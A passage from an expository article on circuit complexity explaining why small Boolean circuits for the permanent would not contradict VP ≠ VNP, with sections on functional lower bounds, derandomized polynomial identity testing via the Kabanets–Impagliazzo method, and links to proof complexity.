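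It does not follow that A computes the permanent. An algebraic circuit computes a formal polynomial, and we know A's polynomial only by its values on matrices of zeros and ones. Many other polynomials have the same values there. For example, the Boolean formula "x OR (x AND y)" is equivalent to x, but the conversion turns it into x + xy − x²y. This is 0 when x = 0 and 1 + y − y = 1 when x = 1, so it equals x on bits. But at x = 2 and y = 1 it equals 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, not 2.

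The same thing happens with the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). Let p be a AND d, and let q be b AND c. The permanent is the number of ones among p and q. Its upper binary digit is p AND q, and its lower digit is (p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q). Converting the gates and adding the digits with weights 2 and 1 gives

ad + bc + abcd(1 − ad)(1 − bc).

The last term is zero whenever the entries are bits. But for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it equals 24·(−3)·(−5) = 360, so the circuit outputs 370 although the permanent is 10. The circuit's polynomial also has degree 8 instead of 2.

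In larger circuits the degree can be exponential in the number of gates, while the permanent has degree only n. High degree is only one symptom of the problem, since x + xy − x²y has degree 3 and is still the wrong polynomial. The November theorems rule out only small circuits that get every coefficient of the permanent right, so a small circuit with wrong coefficients but the right values on bits would not contradict them.

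Shpilka and Yehudayoff's *Arithmetic Circuits* describes this as a general difference between Boolean and algebraic circuit complexity. A Boolean circuit can use any representation of the function, while an algebraic circuit has to produce one particular representation.

### Attempts to repair the argument

The permanent is multilinear, meaning that none of its products contains the same entry twice, so we could try to correct A's polynomial by making it multilinear too. Forbes, Kumar and Saptharishi (2016) note in *Functional lower bounds for arithmetic circuits and connections to boolean circuit complexity* that two multilinear polynomials with the same values on all 0/1 inputs are identical. Since x² = x for bits, we can replace every power of a variable with the variable itself without changing these values. That turns x + xy − x²y into x + xy − xy = x. It also removes the extra term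 in the 2 × 2 example, whose four parts become abcd − abcd − abcd + abcd. Doing the same to A's polynomial would produce exactly the permanent.

But A is a circuit, not a list of terms. Written out, its polynomial may have exponentially many terms, and no cheap operation on the gates is known that lowers all the powers at once. The November theorems in fact show that no such operation can work in general. Ryser's formula for the permanent is a sum, over all strings e of n bits, of

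g(x, e) = Π_j (2e_j − 1) · Π_i (Σ_j e_j·x_ij),

where Π stands for a product, just as Σ stands for a sum. The first product supplies the sign, and the second multiplies the row sums. A circuit of about n² gates, up to a constant factor, computes g. Let g′ be the polynomial that results from replacing every power of each e_j with e_j. On bits, g and g′ are equal. Because g′ is linear in each e_j, its average over e_j = 0 and e_j = 1 is its value at e_j = 1/2. The sum over all 2^n strings is therefore 2^n times the single value g′(x, 1/2, …, 1/2), and this is the permanent. For n = 2,

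g′ = e₁(2e₂ − 1)·ac + e₁e₂·(ad + bc) + e₂(2e₁ − 1)·bd,

and setting e₁ = e₂ = 1/2 and multiplying by 4 leaves ad + bc.

A polynomial-size circuit for g′ would thus give one for the permanent. The November theorems rule out such a circuit for the permanent in every characteristic other than 2. So in those characteristics, lowering the powers in g turns a polynomial with a very small circuit into one with no polynomial-size circuit.

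Another idea is to keep the degree low from the start. The construction in Bürgisser's proof does this by adding a variable for each gate's output, but it then has to sum over all 0/1 values of these variables. The resulting polynomial is in VNP, as the permanent was already known to be, but nothing shows that it is in VP.

Extending the inputs from zeros and ones to all integers does not by itself turn small Boolean circuits for the permanent into small algebraic circuits. Over the rational numbers, a polynomial that agrees with the permanent on all integer matrices must be the permanent. Because the permanent of 0/1 matrices is #P-complete, small Boolean circuits for it would also give small Boolean circuits for matrices of longer integers. But these circuits receive each digit of an entry as a separate input, while an algebraic circuit receives the entry as a single number. Shpilka and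 Yehudayoff point out that Boolean circuits can operate on the binary digits of field elements in ways that algebraic circuits cannot.

A polynomial that gives even the last binary digit of numbers with many digits must have very high degree. If a polynomial in one variable x gives the last binary digit of every whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1, it is zero at all 2^63 even numbers in this range but not zero everywhere, so its degree is at least 2^63. Very high degrees also cause problems for Boolean circuits, and Shpilka and Yehudayoff give this as one motivation for the degree limit in VP. For example, the value of x^(2^n) at x = 2 has 2^n + 1 binary digits, too many for a small Boolean circuit to output.

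### What a program can do with bits

Some fast methods for computing partial information about the permanent depend on operations that algebraic circuits lack. In the simplest case, the last binary digit of an integer matrix's permanent is the same as its determinant's, because signs make no difference modulo 2. Valiant extended this to the last k digits (the permanent modulo 2^k). *Parameterizing the Permanent* (2015) gives the running time of his algorithm as O(n^(4k)), which is polynomial for any fixed k, and reports that Björklund, Husfeldt and Lyckberg lowered it to n^(k+O(1)).

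The method is Gaussian elimination with a correction at each step. Subtracting c times row i from row j lowers the permanent by c times the permanent of the matrix in which a copy of row i replaces row j. For example, in the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), subtracting three times the first row from the second lowers the permanent from 10 to −2. This drop of 12 is three times 4, the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2).

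A matrix with two equal rows always has an even permanent, because its products come in equal pairs. Its permanent is twice a sum of about n²/2 terms, each of which multiplies two entries by the permanent of a matrix with two fewer rows and columns. The factor of 2 means that one needs these smaller permanents only modulo 2^(k−1). Elimination takes about n² steps, each with about n² smaller permanents to compute, so every digit costs a factor of about n⁴. Once only one digit is left, the determinant supplies it. (Elimination also needs an odd entry to work with. If a column has none, expanding the permanent along that column saves a digit as well.)

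*Parallel Polynomial Permanent Mod Powers of 2 and Shortest Disjoint Cycles* (2021) shows that for fixed k, computing the permanent modulo 2^k reduces to computing several determinants modulo 2, which a computer can do in parallel. This puts the problem in ⊕L, a class inside NC². An algebraic circuit over the rational numbers cannot use this method, because every rational number is twice some rational number, so "even" and "odd" have no meaning there.

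The method does not extend to the whole permanent. A 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones can have a permanent with 525 binary digits, and n^(4k) steps with k = 525 is far more than Ryser's formula needs. *Parameterizing the Permanent* also gives evidence that the exponent has to grow with k. The method also works only modulo powers of 2. According to *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (2016), Valiant showed that for every odd prime p, computing the permanent modulo p is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem modulo p. *Parameterizing the Permanent* adds that computing the permanent modulo p is therefore NP-hard under randomized reductions. A fast program for the last digit of the permanent in base 3 would thus give a fast randomized program for SAT, although the last digit in base 2 is easy to compute.

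Working with bits also makes approximation possible. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized algorithm that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed relative error. If a 0/1 matrix records which workers can do which jobs, its permanent counts the complete assignments. The algorithm takes a random walk through these assignments and those that leave one worker and one job free. Incomplete assignments can vastly outnumber complete ones, so the algorithm weights them according to which worker and job are free, choosing the weights so that no kind of assignment is too rare to find.

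To find suitable weights, the algorithm starts from the all-ones matrix, whose counts are easy to work out and whose permanent is n!. It then gradually lowers the entries that should be zero, adjusting the weights at each stage. It also uses the sampled assignments at each stage to estimate the ratio of the new permanent to the previous one. Multiplying n! by all these ratios gives the final estimate. A non-uniform circuit can replace the random choices with a fixed list, as in the proof of Bürgisser's theorem for characteristic 2. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits can therefore estimate the permanent of every 0/1 matrix to within 1%.

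The algorithm of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda approximates the value of the permanent to within a chosen percentage, but only when no matrix entry is negative. With negative entries the products can cancel, and approximating the permanent within a constant factor becomes #P-hard. The algorithm is consistent with Anthropic's bound for border circuits because those circuits have to come arbitrarily close to the permanent in every coefficient.

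Neither method computes the permanent exactly, so neither is evidence that #P functions have small Boolean circuits. But they show that a lower bound on additions and multiplications does not cover other techniques that programs use, such as working with remainders, comparing numbers and making random choices.

On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow gives a different reason to think algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. It is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a depth-2 circuit of AND and OR gates output "true". For a circuit in VP, the similar-sounding question is whether its polynomial is nonzero, and a program can answer that quickly by trying random numbers.

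Converting a formula into a polynomial and running the fast test on it does not solve SAT, for the same reason that the argument about the permanent fails. Solving SAT requires knowing whether the polynomial is nonzero at some 0/1 point, but the test detects whether it is nonzero at any point. For example, the formula "x AND NOT x" is never true, but it converts to x(1 − x), which is −2 at x = 2, so the test would correctly report a nonzero polynomial. Fortnow's comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it concerns how hard it is to analyse a given circuit, not how large a circuit for the permanent has to be.

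### Lower bounds for functions

On 0/1 inputs, algebraic circuits can imitate Boolean ones gate by gate, so the failed argument is missing a lower bound that depends only on values. Forbes and colleagues say that an algebraic circuit functionally computes a polynomial if the two have the same value on every 0/1 input. A functional lower bound proves a minimum size for every such circuit. It implies the same bound for circuits that compute the formal polynomial, because a circuit with the right coefficients also has the right values. The argument would be correct if it used a superpolynomial functional lower bound for the permanent in place of the November theorems. The circuit A could then not exist, so #P would not be contained in P/poly.

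Over a fixed finite field, functional lower bounds for unrestricted algebraic circuits are Boolean lower bounds. Over the field with three elements, for example, a fixed number of Boolean gates can replace each algebraic gate, as in Bürgisser's argument for finite fields. An algebraic circuit with s gates therefore gives a Boolean circuit with O(s) gates that computes the same values on 0/1 inputs. Conversely, the formulas for AND, OR and NOT turn a Boolean circuit into an algebraic one at most four times as large. For a function with values 0 and 1, the smallest circuits of the two kinds thus differ in size by at most a constant factor. A superpolynomial functional lower bound for the permanent over this field would mean that no polynomial-size Boolean circuits compute the permanent of 0/1 matrices modulo 3.

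The November theorems also cover the field with three elements, but only for circuits that compute the permanent as a formal polynomial. A different polynomial can have the same values as the permanent on every matrix over this field, because x³ − x is zero at 0, 1 and 2. The theorems therefore leave open whether some small circuit gives the correct permanent for every matrix with entries in the field.

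A proof that a formal polynomial is hard to compute may have no bearing on how hard it is to compute the polynomial's values on 0/1 inputs. For some polynomials the gap is known to be enormous, at least for restricted circuits. The elementary symmetric polynomial of degree d is the sum of all products of d different variables. Nisan and Wigderson proved an exponential lower bound for it in homogeneous depth-3 circuits, which add up products of d sums of variables. If exactly h of the variables are 1 and the rest are 0, the polynomial's value is the number of ways to choose d things from h. For d = 2 this is h(h − 1)/2, where h is the sum of the variables. Forbes and colleagues point out that, in characteristic 0 or sufficiently large characteristic, a single product of d factors therefore gives the correct value on every 0/1 input. The factors include constants, so the circuit is not strictly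 homogeneous, but its degree is still d. With three variables, (x + y + z)(x + y + z − 1)/2 agrees with xy + xz + yz on 0/1 inputs, but they are different polynomials, since at x = 2 and y = z = 0 the first is 1 and the second is 0.

Most lower bounds for small-depth circuits also use a method that depends on coefficients. It counts how many of a polynomial's partial derivatives are linearly independent. Forbes and colleagues show that two polynomials with the same values on bits can have very different counts. The derivatives of (x₁ + … + xₙ)ⁿ are all multiples of lower powers of the same sum, so only about n of them are independent. Replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself does not change the values on bits, but it raises the count to at least 2^n.

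They therefore use a measure that depends only on values. They fix some of the variables to zeros and ones in many ways and count the linearly independent functions of the other variables that result. With this measure they prove an exponential functional lower bound for depth-3 circuits over any field. Their polynomial, the Nisan–Wigderson polynomial, is in VNP. Its variables form a grid of d rows and m columns, with the columns labelled by the elements of a finite field. It is the sum of m^e products, one for each polynomial p of degree less than e over that field. The product for p multiplies d variables, taking the one in column p(i) from each row i.

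Setting one variable to 1 and the others to 0 in each of the first e rows leaves exactly one product, because exactly one p passes through the chosen positions. That product contains only variables from the remaining rows. If e is slightly less than d/2, different choices leave different products, which gives m^e independent functions. In a depth-3 circuit, each product has at most d factors, and each factor is the sum of a part from the fixed rows and a part from the remaining rows. Multiplying out gives at most 2^d different products of the parts from the remaining rows, whatever values the fixed rows take. A circuit with s products can therefore yield at most s·2^d independent functions, so s must be at least m^e/2^d. With m a suitable power of d, the stated bound is exp(Ω(d log n)), where n is the number of variables.

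For depth-4 circuits, which add up products of sums of products, they prove a bound of exp(Ω(√d · log n)) for a variant of the same polynomial. This result also requires that the circuit raise each variable only to a bounded power, and both theorems limit the total degree to d. These conditions matter because a strong enough functional bound for more general depth-4 circuits would be a new kind of result about Boolean circuits.

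The Boolean class in question is ACC⁰, the problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can solve if they may also use gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number. By a theorem of Yao, Beigel and Tarui, any such circuit is equivalent to a layer of OR gates followed by a final gate whose output depends only on how many of the OR gates are true. The number of OR gates is quasipolynomial, meaning at most 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c, and each has at most a fixed power of log n inputs. Each OR gate becomes a polynomial in its inputs. Adding these polynomials gives the number of true gates, and a polynomial in one variable can turn that number into the final output. The result is a sum of powers of low-degree polynomials, which is a special kind of depth-4 circuit.

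Forbes and colleagues conclude that #P is not contained in ACC⁰ if circuits of this kind need more than quasipolynomial size to compute the permanent on 0/1 matrices, over a field of characteristic 0 or of very large characteristic. By 2016 researchers already had exponential lower bounds for sums of powers of low-degree polynomials when the circuit must compute a formal polynomial. The step from coefficients to values is again missing. The depth-4 theorem does not supply it, because the circuits that come from ACC⁰ may raise polynomials to quasipolynomially high powers. Forbes and colleagues write that an optimist can see this implication as a new approach to ACC⁰, while a pessimist can take it as a sign that functional lower bounds will be very hard to prove.

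### P = NP and VP ≠ VNP together

Even a superpolynomial functional lower bound for the permanent would not prove P ≠ NP, because computing the permanent means counting solutions, while an NP problem only requires deciding whether one exists. If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to P, and by Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 theorem every #P function can be closely approximated in polynomial time. No known theorem shows that these functions could then also be computed exactly in polynomial time. As far as anyone can prove, SAT could have a polynomial-time algorithm while the permanent has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. VP ≠ VNP would then follow from #P ⊄ P/poly by Bürgisser's theorem, which is much the same reason most researchers expected it to be true.

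The other possibility is that #P functions also have fast programs. Such a program for the permanent would lead to the small circuit A, which has the right values on bits but the wrong coefficients. The November theorems imply that the program could not compute the permanents of integer matrices only by adding, subtracting and multiplying the entries in a fixed order, because those operations would form a small algebraic circuit for the formal polynomial. It would have to do something else, such as read the numbers' digits or compare them to choose its next step. Ordinary programs do both, and no known result rules out P = NP and VP ≠ VNP both being true.

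## A Boolean consequence: testing polynomials for zero without randomness

VP ≠ VNP gives a new deterministic algorithm for polynomial identity testing (PIT), the problem of deciding whether a given algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial. It gives no lower bound for Boolean circuits, but the algorithm is still a Boolean result because PIT, like SAT, takes a string of bits as input (here, a description of the circuit) and has a yes-or-no answer. The known fast algorithms for PIT make random choices. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo proved that a polynomial with no small algebraic circuits can be used to replace those choices, and the permanent is now known to be such a polynomial.

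### The random test

A program that can solve PIT can also tell whether two circuits compute the same polynomial, by testing whether their difference is zero. Multiplying everything out would settle the question, but even a small circuit can compute a polynomial with exponentially many terms. Plugging in random numbers is much quicker. For example, a circuit for (x + y)² − x² − y² computes 2xy. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 99, the result is zero only when x or y is zero, which happens for 199 of the 10,000 pairs. One trial therefore has a 1.99% chance of missing that the polynomial is nonzero, and three independent trials all miss it about 8 times in a million. A circuit for (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² gives zero every time because it computes the zero polynomial.

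The Schwartz–Zippel lemma covers the general case. If a nonzero polynomial has degree d, and each variable gets an independent random value from a set S, the result is zero with probability at most d/|S|. In the example this bound is 2/100. For one variable the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, pick one of them, x, and let x^k be its highest power in the polynomial. The coefficient of x^k is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by induction it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x alone, which is zero with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

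When S has d + 1 elements, the bound is below 1, so a nonzero polynomial can't vanish at every point with coordinates in S. A program could therefore avoid randomness by testing all these points, but with t variables there are (d + 1)^t of them. For 100 variables and degree 100, this is more than 10^200. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, which predates the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time.

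### Replacing random numbers with permanents

Kabanets and Impagliazzo reduce the number of variables by replacing each variable of the circuit under test with a permanent whose entries come from a smaller set of new variables, called seeds. If this substitution never turns a nonzero polynomial into zero, a program needs to try only a grid of values for the seeds.

Each permanent uses its own set of seeds. These sets have to overlap because there are fewer seeds than variables, but the overlaps must be small. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson had shown how to choose such sets, and one of their methods uses the same kind of grid as the Nisan–Wigderson polynomial. For permanents of 2 × 2 matrices, the grid can hold 20 seeds in 4 rows, numbered 0 to 3, and 5 columns, numbered 0 to 4. Each pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 4 defines a set containing the seed in column a + b·i (modulo 5) of each row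 i. This gives 25 sets of four seeds, and any two sets share at most one seed because two different lines meet at most once. The 25 permanents can then replace the 25 variables of a circuit, using only 20 seeds. Quadratic polynomials in i would give 125 sets, any two of which share at most two seeds.

For M × M permanents, each set needs M² seeds. The seeds form a grid with M² rows and q columns, where q is a prime a little larger than M², so there are about M⁴ seeds. Polynomials of degree below k give q^k sets, any two of which share at most k − 1 seeds.

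Now suppose the substitution fails for some nonzero polynomial f(y₁, …, yₙ) with a small circuit and moderate degree, so that f becomes zero when we replace all its variables with permanents. The following steps turn this failure into a small circuit for the permanent.

1. Replace the variables one at a time. The polynomial is nonzero at the start and zero at the end, so some single replacement, say of yⱼ, makes it zero.
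2. Go back to the moment before that replacement. Fix all later variables, and all seeds outside the jth set, to constants that keep the polynomial nonzero. This leaves a nonzero polynomial g(x, y), where x stands for the M² seeds in the jth set and y for yⱼ. Replacing y with the permanent of x makes g zero.
3. Check that g has a small circuit. Each permanent that has already replaced a variable shares at most k − 1 seeds with the jth set, and all its other entries are now constants. It is therefore a sum of at most 2^(k−1) products, which is cheap as long as k is small.
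4. Solve the equation g(x, y) = 0 for y. The permanent is one of the solutions.

Kabanets and Impagliazzo carry out the last step with a theorem of Erich Kaltofen: if a polynomial of moderate degree has a small circuit, so do its factors. Here the factor is y minus the permanent. For a factor of this form, Newton's method for finding roots is enough. Take g = y² − (1 + x)², which has the root y = 1 + x. At x = 0 this root equals 1, so we start from y = 1. The derivative of g with respect to y is 2y, which is 2 at the starting point. One step of Newton's method gives

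1 − (1 − (1 + x)²)/2 = 1 + x + x²/2.

Dropping the terms of degree above 1 leaves 1 + x, the exact root. For the permanent, one continues until every term up to degree M is correct and drops the rest. A circuit can do all of this with a number of gates polynomial in n, the degree of g and the size of g's circuit. If the permanent needs more gates than that, f can't exist, and the substitution works for every small circuit.

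### The running time with the new bound

To test circuits of size n, we have to choose M so that the M × M permanent needs more than n^C gates, where C is a constant that covers the cost of these steps. Anthropic's bound is 2^(c·(log M)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. It exceeds n^C once (log M)^(4/3) is larger than (C/c)·log n, which means that

M = 2^O((log n)^(3/4))

is large enough. The number of seeds, about M⁴, has the same form with a larger constant. So does the number of entries in each matrix. The parameter k only has to be about (log n)^(1/4), so 2^(k−1) is far smaller than n.

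If f has degree at most d, the substituted polynomial has degree at most dM in the seeds. A program can therefore give each seed the values 0 to dM, in every combination. With d polynomial in n, the number of combinations is

2^(2^O((log n)^(3/4))).

For each combination the program also computes n permanents. Ryser's formula takes about 2^M steps for each, which fits within the same bound. The total time is 2^(n^o(1)), where o(1) is an exponent that tends to zero as n grows. For large n this is less than 2^(n^0.001) but more than any polynomial.

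This is an application of the 2004 theorem to the 2026 bound. The same calculation for other lower bounds gives the following times.

| Lower bound for the M × M permanent | Size M needed to test circuits of size n | Time for PIT |
|---|---|---|
| Superpolynomial, with no stated rate | n^o(1) | 2^(n^o(1)) |
| OpenAI's, exp(Ω((log M)^(5/4))) | 2^O((log n)^(4/5)) | 2^(2^O((log n)^(4/5))) |
| Anthropic's, 2^Ω((log M)^(4/3)) | 2^O((log n)^(3/4)) | 2^(2^O((log n)^(3/4))) |
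| 2^(M^δ) for some δ > 0 (unproved) | (log n)^O(1) | 2^((log n)^O(1)) |

All these running times depend on the lower bound holding for every large M, as Anthropic's does. VP ≠ VNP by itself guarantees only that the permanent is hard at infinitely many sizes, so the test would then be reliable only for infinitely many n. Even with an exponential lower bound, this method would not run in polynomial time.

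The result has no practical use. If we set the constants to 1, circuits of size n = 2^256 need M = 2^64 and about 2^256 seeds, which is as many as the variables such a circuit could have. Circuits of size n = 2^4096 need about 2^2048 seeds, the square root of n.

The theorem also restricts the degree and the field. The circuit's degree must be at most polynomial in its size, because solving for the permanent takes more gates as the degree of g grows. Over the integers, the limit must apply to the formal degree, which counts each constant as degree one and adds degrees at each multiplication. Otherwise, repeated squaring of constants could produce integers with exponentially many digits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* notes that deciding whether a circuit with no variables computes zero is as hard as PIT over the integers with no degree limit. The new bound gives no algorithm for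 PIT without that limit.

The calculation above also assumes characteristic 0. In characteristic 2, the derivative of y² − (1 + x)² is 2y = 0, so Newton's method would have to divide by zero. In characteristic 0, differentiating g first takes care of a repeated root, but in characteristic p the derivatives may all vanish at the root. Kaltofen's theorem may then provide a circuit only for the permanent raised to a power of p, and the November bounds don't directly rule out such circuits.

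Within these limits, the new test works for circuits of any depth. Before November, there were deterministic subexponential tests for constant-depth circuits in characteristic 0, which *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* credits to lower bounds of Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas combined with a theorem of Chou, Kumar and Solomon. The new test also uses the same list of points, called a hitting set, for every circuit of a given size, so a program can run it without looking inside the circuit.

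Other results show how to turn slightly better-than-trivial hitting sets for circuits with few variables into hitting sets of nearly polynomial size for general circuits. The new list made from permanents doesn't help with this, because it is longer than any polynomial, while the ordinary grid has only polynomially many points when the number of variables is fixed.

### Fast identity testing and lower bounds

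Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a theorem in the other direction, from algorithms to lower bounds. If PIT has a deterministic polynomial-time or even subexponential-time algorithm, then NEXP has problems with no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, or the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits over the integers, or both. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, in which a program may take 2^(n^k) steps to check a proposed solution, which can itself be exponentially long. The theorem also holds if the PIT algorithm is nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess a string and check it.

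To prove this, suppose that both alternatives are false. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson showed in 2002 that if NEXP has small Boolean circuits, then NEXP equals MA, the class in which a randomized program checks a short proof. MA is inside the polynomial hierarchy, so by Toda's theorem a polynomial-time program that is given exact permanents on request could solve every problem in NEXP.

A nondeterministic program could also obtain those permanents for itself. It guesses a circuit C_k for the permanent of each size k, and checks that C₁(x) = x and that each C_k obeys the rule for expanding a permanent along its first row. For 2 × 2 matrices, for instance, it checks that

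C₂(a, b, c, d) − a·C₁(d) − b·C₁(c)

is the zero polynomial. These checks are instances of PIT, so the program can do them without random numbers. If all the checks succeed, the circuits are correct. Every problem in NEXP would then have a nondeterministic algorithm that takes subexponential time. This contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, by which some problems in NEXP need more time than that.

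The November proofs supply this theorem's hypothesis, because the theorem's proof uses PIT only for circuits of moderate degree, and those now have a subexponential test. But the November proofs also prove the algebraic alternative, so the theorem holds whether or not NEXP has small Boolean circuits. The theorem's proof by contradiction can no longer assume that a small circuit for the permanent exists.

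Keeping track of the running times doesn't help either. Suppose that NEXP has small Boolean circuits and that the m × m permanent has circuits of size 2^((log m)^a). With the new test, the argument reaches a contradiction exactly when a < 4/3. It therefore proves only that NEXP lacks small Boolean circuits or the permanent needs circuits of about the size that Anthropic's theorem already proves necessary.

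A faster test could still yield something new. If deterministic PIT took polynomial time, the same argument would work even for circuits of size 2^(m^o(1)). It would follow that NEXP lacks polynomial-size Boolean circuits or that the permanent needs circuits of size 2^(m^ε), for some ε > 0 and infinitely many m, and nobody has proved either of these.

### What remains of the later refinements

Many refinements of the theorem also conclude that either a Boolean lower bound or an algebraic one holds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* quotes one showing that if PIT over the integers is in NP, then either the permanent is hard or some problem in NE needs Boolean circuits of more than 2^n/(2n) gates. NE is the part of NEXP where checking takes time 2^O(n). The circuit bound is nearly the largest possible for any function of n bits.

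The paper's main theorem removes the assumption about PIT and shows unconditionally that either NE needs Boolean circuits of that size or VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰ over the integers, the constant-free version of Valiant's conjecture. The proof uses a fast enough deterministic test for the identities it needs. Over the integers, a polynomial is zero exactly when the sum of the squares of its coefficients is zero, and for these structured circuits a program can compute that sum without writing out all the coefficients.

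The same paper proves that VP ≠ VNP over any single field implies VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰. The November proofs therefore establish the algebraic alternative here too, so the theorem leaves the circuit size of NE open.

The paper's results on polynomials of constant degree d over a finite field can also no longer be used to prove Boolean lower bounds. A program can test a circuit of size s with t variables by computing all the coefficients, in time of order s·t^d. The paper lowers this to s·t^(d−1), mostly by trying only points with at most d − 1 nonzero coordinates. It then shows that saving any further factor of t^ε would imply either the lower bound for NE or a lower bound of N^(1+δ), for some δ > 0, for an explicit polynomial in O(N) variables. The second bound is now known to hold. The polynomial can encode any logical formula with three variables per clause, so it can express the permanent when its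 variables are given suitable values. By the November theorems, it therefore needs superpolynomial circuits in every characteristic other than 2. In characteristic 2, the same argument works with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in place of the permanent.

Marco Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova published several refinements in *Tighter Connections between Derandomization and Circuit Lower Bounds* (2015). One concerns finite fields, where the original proof fails because the permanent gives a count only modulo p. They showed that a nondeterministic subexponential algorithm for PIT over a finite field implies an algebraic lower bound for some multilinear polynomial whose values a program can verify in nondeterministic exponential time. The permanent in odd characteristic and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in characteristic 2 are such polynomials, so this conclusion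 is now known without assuming such an algorithm exists. Their result for PIT over the integers also concludes with an algebraic lower bound.

Another of their theorems can still give a Boolean lower bound, because its conclusion has no algebraic alternative. It shows that a strong enough derandomization of promise-BPP would imply a superpolynomial Boolean lower bound for NEXP ∩ coNEXP, the problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time. The new test for polynomials does not provide this derandomization, which would have to handle tasks such as estimating what fraction of its inputs a given Boolean circuit accepts.

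### Why P = BPP does not follow

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P. The new algorithm for PIT is too slow to show that even low-degree PIT is in P. Also, a fast deterministic algorithm for PIT is not known to give one for every problem in BPP.

For a fixed input, a randomized program amounts to a Boolean circuit whose inputs are the random bits. A deterministic program that replaces it must determine whether the circuit accepts most or few settings of those bits. PIT only determines whether a polynomial is zero. For example, the AND of 100 bits becomes the polynomial x₁·x₂·…·x₁₀₀, which is not zero, but the circuit accepts only one of its 2^100 inputs. For larger circuits, converting the circuit to a polynomial can also raise the degree beyond what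 the new test covers.

One could instead feed the program bits taken from permanents of 0/1 matrices, with overlapping sets of seeds as before. This is close to how Nisan and Wigderson first used such sets. If the program behaved differently on these bits than on random ones, their argument would turn the program into a small Boolean circuit that predicts bits of the permanent better than chance. The November theorems do not rule out such a circuit. Impagliazzo and Wigderson (1997) derived P = BPP from the assumption that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs Boolean circuits of size 2^Ω(n).

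Without any such assumption, Clemens Lautemann's theorem places BPP at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the formula behind the theorem. Repeating a program lowers its error to 2^(−n) on inputs of length n. Suppose the repeated program uses n^k random bits. If the answer is yes, there are n^k strings such that, for every string y, XORing y with at least one of them gives random bits that make the program accept. If the answer is no, the set of accepting strings is so small that n^k shifted copies of it can't cover every y. This is a second-level condition, so P = NP would also imply P = BPP.

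### Other derandomization results of 2026

Two other results from 2026 remove randomness completely from narrower tasks. One concerns bipartite matching, the problem of giving each of n workers a different job that they can do. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a paper by Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf that places this problem in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many parallel processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Earlier parallel methods this fast date from the 1980s and needed random bits.

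Matching is a special case of PIT. We can represent it by a matrix with a separate variable x_ij in row i and column j if worker i can do job j, and 0 otherwise. Each complete assignment contributes a different product to the determinant, so no products cancel. The determinant is therefore a nonzero polynomial exactly when a complete assignment exists.

To find an assignment, Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani gave each allowed pair a random whole-number weight w and replaced its variable with 2^w. For two workers who can both do both jobs, the weights might give a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (8, 2), whose determinant is 4 − 32 = −28. The largest power of 2 that divides it is 2², so the lightest assignment has weight 2. If all the weights were 1, the two products would cancel. Random weights from a large enough range make the lightest assignment unique with probability at least 1/2, and then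 its product cannot cancel. The 2026 paper derandomizes this algorithm. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Yeyuan Chen says the paper was inspired by his own work on subspace designs, which come from coding theory. The new test based on permanents applies to far more polynomials, but for matching it would be much slower than existing polynomial-time programs.

The other result, L = RL = BPL, is about memory. L is the class of problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory. RL and BPL also allow random bits, and a program may err on only one kind of answer in RL but on both kinds in BPL. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the results OpenAI released in October included a full derandomization of these classes. A Lean proof followed. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists work on identity testing for polynomials in which xy and yx count as different,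 and on deterministic factoring of polynomials over prime fields.

L = RL = BPL doesn't bring P = BPP much closer, because BPL was already known to be inside P. A randomized program with about log n bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states. A deterministic polynomial-time program can list them all, write down the probability of moving from any state to any other, and multiply the resulting matrices to find the probability of acceptance. The new result is that this can be done with far less memory. The same method doesn't work for BPP, because a randomized polynomial-time program can have exponentially many states, which is too many to list.

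## What the result means for the length of logical proofs

VP ≠ VNP is also relevant to proof complexity, the study of how long proofs of logical formulas have to be. A tautology is a formula that is true for every choice of values for its variables. Its negation is unsatisfiable, so proving a tautology amounts to refuting an unsatisfiable formula. A satisfiable formula has a short certificate, the values that satisfy it, but an unsatisfiable formula has no obvious short certificate because one would have to rule out every choice of values.

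The class NP consists of the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. The class coNP is defined the same way for "no" answers. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, and it is also in NP if and only if NP = coNP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because reversing the answers of a program that decides a problem gives a program that decides the problem's complement. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

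### Proof systems

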